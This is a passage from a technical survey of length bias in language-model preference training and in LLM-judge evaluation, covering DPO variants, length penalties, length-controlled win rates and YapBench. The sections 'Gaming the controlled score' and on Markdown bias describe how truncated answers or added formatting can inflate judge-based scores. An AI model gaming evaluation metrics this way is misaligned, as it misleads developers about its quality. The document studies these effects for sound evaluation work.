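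The experimental evidence is better. Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-13B-SFT, on each set and averaged its scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction-following, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. DPO scored 51.0 with the longer-preferred set and 40.6 with the shorter-preferred set, where the instruction-following score fell from the starting model's 37.2 to 6.0. When they replaced the sum with their own correction, SamPO, the average for the shorter-preferred set rose to 49.7, and since the pairs were the same, the difference must come from the loss.

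This shows that summing can ruin training when preferred answers are consistently shorter. It is less direct evidence of why ordinary DPO models write long answers, because the benchmarks measure accuracy, not length.

Both accounts could be true. The sum could push a model toward longer answers early in training, and the implicit reward, unconstrained at those lengths, could then push it further. Training on pairs of equal length would help separate the two explanations. In such pairs the sum and the mean always rank the answers alike, so summing favors neither. If DPO still produced much longer answers, something other than the sum would have to be the cause. A rougher test is to keep ordinary pairs and replace the sum, as the following methods do.

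### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score each answer by its mean log-probability and drop the reference policy altogether:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here γ is a *target margin*, the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. One reason for using the mean log-probability is that it resembles what matters when the model generates text, which it does without a reference policy. In about half of the training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer had the lower mean log-probability.

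Length causes a different problem in losses that have no reference policy, such as SimPO. No token has a log-probability above zero, so the summed log-probability of a long answer is almost always lower than that of a short one. When the preferred answer is the longer of the two, training can rank it first only by inflating its token probabilities. In DPO, the reference policy's log-probability also falls with length, so taking the ratio cancels much of the effect. SimPO has no such ratio and depends heavily on dividing by length. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, models wrote long, repetitive text.

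In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 questions against a fixed baseline. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model's answers would win at equal length. For a model built on Mistral-7B, removing SimPO's division by answer length cut this rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, while ordinary DPO scored 15.1%. Across four settings, with models built on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, full SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points.

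With a β of 2 and a target margin γ of 1, both in the range Meng and colleagues recommend, the preferred answer's mean log-probability per token must lead by 0.5 before the pair's weight in the gradient falls to a half. At that lead, a typical token in the preferred answer is about 65% more probable than one in the other answer. Raising γ improved win rates at first and then lowered them, and it reduced the likelihood of the preferred answers.

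Later work criticises both the margin and the missing reference policy. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that the loss keeps applying a strong gradient after the preferred answer scores higher, whether or not that answer is factually correct. According to *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025), SimPO widens the gap between the two answers without controlling either one's probability, so the preferred answer can become less likely as long as the other falls faster. The paper's proposed method limits this decline and reaches similar margins.

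SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, but this doesn't clearly make answers shorter. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its mean log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. But the DPO models wrote answers about as long as the SimPO models' answers, or slightly shorter. After SimPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were 4% shorter and Gemma-2-9B-it's were 17% longer. The two models had different training pairs, which may explain the difference.

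When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on the Anthropic dialogues, its answers became too short, averaging 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. Where the preferred answer in the data was "I'll give you the links.", the SimPO model wrote just "Sure!". GPT-4 still rated the SimPO model's answers above the starting model's 79% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO, so the win rate alone would not have revealed the problem. On TL;DR, SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens, some were ungrammatical, and the win rate was 33%.

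Dividing by length may be part of the reason. *The Alignment Paradox* derives a gradient in which each token of the preferred answer gets a push proportional to β/|y_w|, so at equal weight, a token in a 15-token answer gets twenty times the push of one in a 300-token answer. SimPO also has no reference policy to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. The settings may also have been poor for this model, since Meng and colleagues stress that all these methods need careful tuning.

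### Length-normalised DPO and SamPO

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference policy and has no target margin. It replaces the sum of log ratios with their mean:

$$\Delta_{\text{LN}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Means are much smaller than sums, so beta has to be larger. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) uses a beta of 5 for its small mathematics model. At that value, the 100-token answer in the earlier example scores 5 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.1 higher than the 300-token one.

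In the results of Lu and colleagues, "length-normed DPO" refers to the loss from Park and colleagues, which, despite the name, penalises the difference in length and does not divide by length. Lu and colleagues call their own averaged version DPO-SANorm. It takes the means and then multiplies them by the average length of the two answers to return them to the scale of a sum.

SamPO, the method they recommend, compares equal numbers of tokens. If m is the length of the shorter answer, it draws m tokens at random from the longer one and sums only those:

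$$\Delta_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta\sum_{t \in S_w}\ell_t(y_w) - \beta\sum_{t \in S_l}\ell_t(y_l), \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = m = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

The shorter answer keeps all its tokens, so its total in the example stays at 4, while 100 random tokens from the long answer add up to about 2. Averaged over many draws, Δ is beta times m times the difference between the two means. On average, SamPO therefore ranks a pair as length-normalised DPO would, but the gap between the answers grows with the length of the shorter one.

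Lu and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback, starting from Tulu2-13B-SFT. These are the results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mean tokens | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 262 | 10.0% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% |
| DPO-SANorm (averaged) | 283 | 14.5% |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% |

Averaging removed most of DPO's extra length with little loss in win rate. SamPO removed about a third of it but won more often. Lu and colleagues attribute SamPO's higher win rate to sampling, which preserves the variation among tokens that averaging removes. But the two methods also scale the difference between the answers differently, so the comparison doesn't show that sampling itself helps.

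SamPO didn't always shorten answers. With Pythia 2.8B, its responses on the Anthropic dialogues averaged 113 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO, but its TL;DR summaries averaged 70 tokens, compared with 54 for DPO. SamPO had the higher win rate on both datasets.

Human annotators also judged answers from a much larger model, based on Qwen1.5-72B, in reading comprehension, reasoning and role-play. They accepted 78% of its answers after training with SamPO, 72% after DPO and 70% with neither method. They could mark an answer only as incorrect or acceptable, so these figures show little about whether the answers were too long.

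### LD-DPO

Liu and colleagues keep the sum but give less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends beyond the shorter one. With m again the length of the shorter answer, and a weight κ between 0 and 1, they replace an answer's log-probability with

$$\log \hat{\pi}(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le m}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \kappa\sum_{t > m}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At κ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at κ = 0 the extra tokens don't count. If the weighting applies to both models in the log ratio and the log ratio is spread evenly across tokens, the 300-token answer in the example scores 2 for its first 100 tokens and 4κ for the rest. It ties with the short answer at κ = 0.5 and loses below that.

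Unlike SamPO, LD-DPO always discounts the end of the longer answer. If that answer is about ibuprofen and ends with a warning about ulcers, the warning counts for less than the opening sentence. Developers do want the discount when the answer ends with an offer of further help.

The tests used UltraFeedback and six starting models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models from base models, and the other three had already been trained for chat by their developers. The table gives mean answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2, in tokens.

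| Model | Start | DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 220 | 266 | 246 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 471 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 167 | 235 | 194 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 374 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 173 | 204 | 181 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 430 | 399 | 356 |

LD-DPO produced answers 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's and had the highest length-controlled win rate in all six settings. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, its win rate was 44.0%, compared with 40.2% for DPO. SamPO beat DPO in all six settings, but SimPO did so in only three.

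The comparison is probably biased in LD-DPO's favor. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of κ and seem to have chosen the best for each model by its benchmark scores, but they list only one setting for SimPO. The best values for the chat models were 0.3 for Llama2-13B, 0.5 for Llama3-8B and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B. They take this to mean that stronger models are less affected by length and lose more when the extra tokens are discounted, but three models are too few to establish that.

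They also applied the discount to one side at a time with Llama3-8B-Instruct. Discounting only preferred answers cut the mean length from 393 tokens to 352, and discounting only dispreferred answers cut it to 351. The second result is surprising because, if training against long dispreferred answers taught the model to write less, weakening that training should have made its answers longer. The result fits the asymmetry that Liu and colleagues propose, in which making a long dispreferred answer less likely does little to make the short preferred one more likely.

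### Normalisation does not reward brevity

Length normalisation scores an answer by its mean log ratio per token, so a 50-token answer and a 500-token answer with the same mean get the same score, whereas a length penalty would lower the score of the longer one. Normalisation does not change the preference labels, so if raters prefer longer answers, for good reasons or bad, the model still learns from those choices.

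Normalisation can even favour long answers. Ordinary DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of an answer by e^{r/β}/Z(x), so two answers with equal rewards get the same factor whatever their lengths. This holds because the implicit reward is a sum. The sum is therefore no mistake in DPO's derivation, and any bias it causes must arise on the way to the optimum or in how the model generalises. If length-normalised DPO fitted the same rewards perfectly, the result would instead be

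$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,|y|\,(r(x,y) - c(x))/\beta}$$

where c(x) is whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a beta of 5 and answers whose reward is 0.1 above c(x). A 100-token answer becomes about 7 times as likely and a 300-token one about 400 times as likely. For answers 0.1 below c(x), the same factors apply in reverse. Normalisation equalises the change per token, so over a whole answer it raises good long answers more than good short ones and lowers bad long answers more than bad short ones. Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, so this doesn't predict how long a model's answers will be, but it gives no reason to expect short ones.

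The lengths in the six settings are consistent with this. Models trained with SimPO or SamPO always wrote less than those trained with DPO, but more than the starting model. SamPO better isolates the effect of the token sum, because SimPO also drops the reference policy and adds a margin. On average, length grew about 60% as much with SamPO as with DPO. So the sum seems to explain a substantial part of the growth, and the rest probably comes from the preferences in the data and how the model generalises beyond them.

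How much DPO lengthens answers also depends on the setup. Lu and colleagues found that Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers were 422 tokens long after DPO, compared with 421 before. Liu and colleagues found that the same model wrote 21% more after DPO, although both groups trained on UltraFeedback and measured length on AlpacaEval 2.

Prignano and colleagues trained *Limite 1B*, a recent open model, with length-normalised DPO so that the training would favour neither shorter nor longer responses. In each training pair, a 32-billion-parameter model had written the preferred worked solution to a mathematics problem, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model the dispreferred one. After this training, Limite 1B's responses, which include its reasoning, were still 19% to 59% longer on seven mathematics benchmarks. On the 2025 paper of AIME, a US mathematics competition, mean response length rose from 27,725 tokens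 to 35,506.

With a response limit of about 127,000 tokens, the longer responses came with higher accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 4 to 9 points. With a limit of about 61,000 tokens, accuracy rose on three and fell on four, probably because more responses hit the limit. Prignano and colleagues report no run with the ordinary summed loss, so it is unclear whether normalisation reduced the growth in length or contributed to it.

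Their next stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers, made responses 35% to 48% shorter than after DPO. They set a cap of 61,440 tokens, partly to encourage concise reasoning. Accuracy at the higher limit stayed within 3 points on every benchmark. The model may have needed fewer tokens because it had become better at mathematics, but much of the length it had gained under a length-normalised loss was unnecessary.

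## Comparing quality at equal length

Suppose a developer adds a length penalty, and the new model wins only 40% of comparisons with the old one. The developer can't tell from this raw win rate whether the new model's answers are worse or the judge favours the old model's answers because they are longer.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. These instructions change content as well as length, so the 41-point difference isn't all bias toward longer answers. But a ranking that moves this much with one sentence in the prompt is weak evidence of which model is better.

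### How strongly judges favour length

The padded pairs in *Judging the Judges* give the cleanest recent measurement. In each of the 50 pairs, one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picked the longer response minus the share in which it picked the shorter. Three judges favoured padding, including Llama 3.3, which scored +0.44, a net difference of 22 pairs. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, but these are net differences of only two and six pairs, which is weak evidence that either judge favours shorter responses.

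*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much smaller biases. It tested 21 judges, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions with answers from various models. GPT-4o-mini had the largest verbosity bias, at 0.010, and 17 of the judges were below 0.005.

The two studies measure bias differently, so 0.010 and 0.44 aren't on the same scale. MT-Bench answers also vary in quality, which gives a judge other reasons to choose, whereas the padded pairs differ in little except elaboration. A judge that uses length mainly to break ties would look almost unbiased on MT-Bench and strongly biased on the padded pairs. *Reliability without Validity* used one rubric and one measure of length difference, and cautions against concluding that the bias has gone. A developer would do better to test the judge they plan to use on padded pairs. Results for newer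 judges may not apply to AlpacaEval 2, since its judge is a version of GPT-4 Turbo from 2023.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues keep the biased judge and correct its verdicts afterwards with a logistic regression. Leaving out the baseline's own constants, which the model's constants can absorb, their formula for the probability that model m beats the baseline on prompt x is

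$$P(m \text{ wins} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m + \varphi_m \tanh\big(\Delta_x / s\big) + \psi_m \gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term, θ_m, is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. In the second term, Δ_x is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ_m is how much length affects the model's results. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less: it equals 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, and it never exceeds 1. In the last term, γ_x is how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ_m is how strongly the model's results depend on that difficulty.

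The estimate of γ_x comes from a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard. The other three numbers come from a separate regression for each model on its 805 comparisons, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the others. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and average the predictions over all N prompts:

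$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m + \psi_m \gamma_x\big)$$

A baseline compared with itself still scores 50%, so the result reads like an ordinary win rate.

In an invented example, two models called Terse and Wordy are each compared with a baseline on two prompts. Terse has a θ of −0.2 and writes answers one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Wordy has a θ of −0.6 and writes answers one standard deviation longer. For both models φ is 1, and the prompt term is +1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. On the first prompt, Terse's raw log-odds are −0.2 − 0.76 + 1 = 0.04, which gives it a 51% chance of winning. Removing the length term of −0.76 raises the log-odds to 0.8 and the chance of winning to 69%.

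| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, raw | 51% | 12% | 32% |
| Wordy, raw | 76% | 30% | 53% |
| Terse, length-controlled | 69% | 23% | 46% |
| Wordy, length-controlled | 60% | 17% | 38% |

Wordy leads by 21 points on the raw win rate and trails by 8 on the length-controlled rate. Rankings of real models can reverse in the same way. Snorkel's DPO-trained version of Mistral wrote answers nearly twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's. Its raw win rate was 34.9%, compared with 29.0% for Opus, but its length-controlled win rate was 30.0%, compared with 40.4% for Opus.

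The regression can estimate φ only from variation in the model's own answers. Roughly, φ measures whether the model does better on prompts where its answer is longer relative to the baseline's. If all of Terse's answers were exactly one standard deviation shorter, the length term would be the same in every comparison, and the regression couldn't separate it from θ.

Dubois and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence that the correction works. After the correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo score 41.9% and 51.6%, which is 10 points apart instead of 41. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, also rises from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This improvement is suggestive (a bootstrap test gives a p-value of 0.07), but it can't show that the length bias has gone, because Arena's voters may favour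 longer answers too.

### Style control in Arena rankings

Voters on Chatbot Arena seem to choose longer answers more often, according to *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, which then ran the site. Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each model a strength score. Style control adds a term for the difference in length between the two answers and three more for differences in Markdown headers, bold text and lists, then ranks the models by strength alone.

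LMSYS's regression measures length as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap is therefore about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then normalises these values. One unit of the normalised length difference adds 0.249 to the log-odds, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%. The coefficients for the Markdown features are much smaller, between 0.019 and 0.031. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, LMSYS's has a single length coefficient for all models.

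Controlling for length alone dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th, and controlling for Markdown as well dropped it to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th with the length control alone and to 10th with both. Correcting only for length can therefore leave much of the effect of style in the ranking.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. If a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, the length coefficient will include some of the explanation's value. Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, and its *Sentiment Control* repeats the warning. None of these adjustments checks whether an answer is true. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that also counts factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

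### Matching the length of the reference answer

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, prefer to compare answers of similar length. They split the quality a judge sees into two parts. *Desirability* is the probability that the judge will accept the answer, which depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, measured with conditional entropy, and it tends to rise with length.

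They tested the split by changing one part at a time. Repeating GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times made it longer without adding information, and it won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Biased, illogical or toxic answers with about as much information as the original also lost. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, answers with more information won more often. This suggests that the judge rewards content rather than length alone. It doesn't show that readers wanted all of that content, because information mass includes irrelevant facts as well as useful ones.

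The AdapAlpaca benchmark uses AlpacaEval's questions, with five reference answers to each. GPT-4 Turbo wrote these to fit length bands of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each answer with the reference from the same band, so a 700-word answer is compared with the 600–800-word reference.

Hu and colleagues used it to measure how much of DPO's apparent gain comes from length. DPO made the answers of three Tulu 2 models 39% to 45% longer. It raised their win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, so 68% to 84% of the gain remained after matching for length. But the models started with win rates as low as 4%, where a point means more than it does near 50%. In log-odds, the unit of both regressions above, 53% to 67% of the gain remained. By both measures, DPO improved these models, though by less than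 the raw win rates suggested.

However, the bands are so wide that the method can compare a 30-word answer with a 190-word reference. It is therefore weakest for the very short answers that a strong length penalty might produce.

### The same answer at another length

If the one-line answer to the ibuprofen question, "Yes, follow the dose on the packet", were 100 words long, it could include the warning about ulcers, a list of brand names or three sentences of reassurance. The length alone doesn't determine which. AlpacaEval's regression estimates an average effect of length from the same model's longer answers to other prompts. This is extrapolation when the model almost never writes answers as long as the baseline's.

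"Equal length" can also mean two things. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if it wrote as much as the baseline, while AdapAlpaca measures how often it wins against a reference about as short as its own answer. Hu and colleagues had 25 people who work on or study language models judge the same sets of answers, once against AlpacaEval's usual reference and once against the length-matched one.

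| Answers | People, usual reference | People, matched reference | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, "quality" prompt | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B, concise | 5.7% | 7.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 9.2% | 8.6% | 31.0% |

The length-controlled rate isn't meant to predict choices between answers of different lengths, so Hu and colleagues aren't quite fair when they compare the last column with the first and conclude that the rate is badly out of line with human preference. The middle column is a better comparison. It is within 6 points of the controlled rate for GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers, but for the other two models' concise answers, the controlled rate is about 20 points higher. Some of that gap may come from the wide lowest band,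 and some from these models being worse at writing briefly than at length. The second possibility matters to a developer who plans to release a model that writes short answers, because the controlled rate is an estimate for longer answers that users will never see.

The adjustment can also remove credit for useful detail. The "quality" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. People preferred the results 58.9% of the time at matched length, yet the controlled rate shows no gain over GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers. This is expected, because the regression's length term captures everything in the judge's choices that correlates with length. The choices alone can't show whether the longer answer deserved to win.

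Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that wanting to compare models at equal length is a simplifying assumption. There is good reason to hold length fixed when testing whether a training method did more than lengthen answers, but not when choosing a medical assistant, because a model that includes the warning about ulcers will often write more as a result. Reporting the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the mean length together at least shows when the correction changes which model comes out ahead.

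### Gaming the controlled score

Dubois and colleagues tried to game their own length-controlled metric. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost and the intact ones won, so shortness appeared to explain the losses, and the regression predicted a much higher win rate at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

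As a defence, they add a small penalty on the size of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model's weakness and only then to length. The penalty cut the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. They also tried two simpler corrections. The length-balanced rate is the average of two win rates, one on prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline and one on prompts where it wrote less. The length-normalised rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

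| Metric | Rank correlation with Arena | Variation between concise, ordinary and detailed prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Nobody would release a model that cuts its answers to a few characters, but training for brevity could accidentally cause a milder version of the same problem. If the model gives its shortest answers to the questions it is least able to answer, those answers will lose because they are poor, but the regression will attribute some of the losses to length. A developer can check for this by reading the shortest losing answers.

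Formatting is easier to exploit than length because AlpacaEval corrects only for length. In *Judging the Judges*, all five judges favoured Markdown over plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.10 to +0.76. Every judge except Llama 3.3 had a higher score for Markdown than for length. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A model could therefore raise its length-controlled win rate by adding headings and bullet points.

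A more basic limit is that the length-controlled win rate still measures a judge's preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. AlpacaEval does have each model write new answers, which matters because Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a length correction that worked from one that shifted the bias to another trait.

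### YapBench

For some prompts, excess length can be measured without a judge. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Sixty are empty or ambiguous messages, such as ":):):)" or "help", where the model should ask what the user wants or briefly acknowledge the message. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or a command.

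For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient, such as "George Orwell" for the author of *1984*. They cut each answer until removing anything more would have spoiled it, and they revised or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. A response's YapScore is the number of characters by which it exceeds this minimal answer:

$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; \text{response length} - \text{minimal length})$$

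The score excludes Markdown symbols and any separate reasoning text. A model's YapIndex is the mean of its median scores in the three categories. GPT-5.2, for example, had medians of 190 for ambiguous messages, 49.5 for facts and 21 for code, so its YapIndex is 86.8.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models, the newest from late 2025. These are some of the results, in excess characters:

| Model | Ambiguous | Fact | Code | YapIndex |
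|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model in the table, wrote the least excess text of all 76. Newer models had a slight tendency to write more of it (r = 0.21 across 57 models with known release dates). The differences between kinds of prompt are more informative. GPT-5 had the lowest median excess of any model on factual questions, but it wrote about 270 unneeded characters in response to an ambiguous message. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 also described the mould, the wartime production and the Nobel Prize. Turning on a reasoning mode had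 no consistent effect. It raised Qwen-Plus's index from 267 to 800 and lowered DeepSeek V3.2's from 426 to 215.

Borisov and colleagues attribute the excess length partly to preference training, but the benchmark can't test that because it compares finished models that differ in many other ways. The score also counts every extra character as waste. If asked whether 91 is prime, a model would score worse for answering "No, it is 7 × 13" than for answering "No", although the longer answer is more useful.

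YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that almost any chat model can answer its prompts. It also doesn't penalise answers for being too short. A wrong answer such as "Rome" for the capital of Australia would get a perfect score. The benchmark is therefore suitable for testing a model before and after a length penalty only if the developer also checks the answers and tries the model on prompts that need long ones. Borisov and colleagues plan to add a set of such prompts as a control.

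## Forms of length reward

To shorten answers, a developer can penalize every token, penalize only the tokens beyond a limit, compare the lengths of different answers, or scale down the whole reward as length grows. Each method creates a different incentive to stop writing. In the formulas below, ℓ is the length of a response in tokens and R is its reward before any adjustment for length. In preference training, R comes from a reward model. Much of the recent work on length instead uses mathematics problems, where an automatic checker sets R to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

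### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Papers on this subject often call any length term that developers add to a reward "reward shaping". In reinforcement learning theory, the phrase has a stricter meaning, usually traced to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. There, it means changing the reward to make learning easier without changing which policy is best.

Very few changes to the reward for a single response meet this condition. If a developer adds a term f(x, y) to the reward, the best policy under the usual KL objective becomes

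$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,(R(x,y) + f(x,y))/\beta}$$

If f depends only on the prompt, it leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. But if f is higher by d for one response than for another, the odds of the first against the second are multiplied by e^{d/β}. GRPO also removes any shift that depends only on the prompt, because it subtracts the group's mean reward.

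Rewarding each token separately doesn't avoid this. Strict shaping scores the text so far and gives the model a reward equal to each change in that score. Over a complete response, these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, and the final score has to be the same for every finished response. A developer who subtracted 0.001 per token in this way would have to add the full amount back at the end, so a 400-token answer would lose no more reward than a 40-token one.

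A length penalty is meant to change which policy is best, so no later reward cancels it. The guarantee that strict shaping leaves the best policy unchanged therefore doesn't apply. Anyone defending the penalty has to show that the new best policy is better than the old one.

### A price per token

The linear penalty is

$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda \ell$$

An extra token is worth writing only if it adds at least λ to the reward. With λ = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the penalty cuts the odds of an answer 100 tokens longer than an equally good alternative to about 37% of what they would otherwise be. DPO has no explicit reward, so the penalty becomes a length margin in the loss.

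The length penalty can vary by prompt. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several length rewards for reasoning models, including ALP, which multiplies the penalty weight λ by the share of sampled answers that are correct. If the model samples eight answers, the penalty per token is eight times as large on a problem it always solves as on one it solves once. One version of another method, L1, penalises answers by their distance from a target length, whether they are longer or shorter, as the length-only reward of Singhal and colleagues did.

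It is hard to know what λ should be. A developer may have a fair idea of how long summaries ought to be, but no idea what a token is worth in units of reward. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, let the developer specify the length instead. Their method, MOPO, maximises one objective while keeping others within limits. For length, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(y \succ y')\,] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \ell_{\text{low}} \le \mathbb{E}[\ell] \le \ell_{\text{high}}$$

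where p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that the model's response beats one from a comparison policy, and τ has the role of beta. MOPO attaches a multiplier to each limit. Applied to length, its general solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y) + (\lambda_{\text{low}} - \lambda_{\text{high}})\,\ell}{\tau}\right)$$

where p(y) is the average of p(y ≻ y′) over the comparison responses. While answers are too long on average, λ_high rises. While they are too short, λ_low rises. If neither limit matters, both multipliers are zero. The constraint is therefore a linear penalty whose weight the training finds for itself, and it turns into a bonus for length when answers become too short. A plain length penalty has no such protection.

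The limits apply only to the average. If half the answers have 50 tokens and half have 350, their mean of 200 satisfies a range of 150 to 250, although no answer falls inside it. Averaging across prompts is partly an advantage, because short replies to yes-or-no questions can offset long proofs. Estimates from a finite dataset can be wrong, so MOPO applies its limits to a pessimistic estimate. When Agnihotri and colleagues tried several ranges on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, the mean length fell within the range each time, and they report that helpfulness improved.

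A price per token also has to be weighed against whatever else the reward pays for. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a method from the Chinese company Baidu for making long answers more factual, combine six terms:

$$\hat{R} = \kappa R_{\text{recall}} + \gamma R_{\text{precision}} + \mu R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{preference}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}}, \qquad \kappa + \gamma + \mu = 1$$

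R_recall is the share of verified checklist facts that the answer covers. R_precision is the share of mentioned checklist facts that the answer gets right, and R_truth is the average truthfulness score of all its claims. A preference reward model has a weight of only 0.1, and R_length penalises answers that are too long or repetitive.

Suppose the checklist has ten facts and κ is 1/3. Covering one more fact then adds about 0.033 to the reward through recall, so a 20-token sentence stating it raises the total reward if the length penalty is less than about 0.0017 per token. With a higher penalty, the model earns more by leaving the fact out, unless the other terms make up the difference. A developer can calculate this threshold only because the reward assigns a value to each fact, whereas an ordinary reward model gives just a single score.

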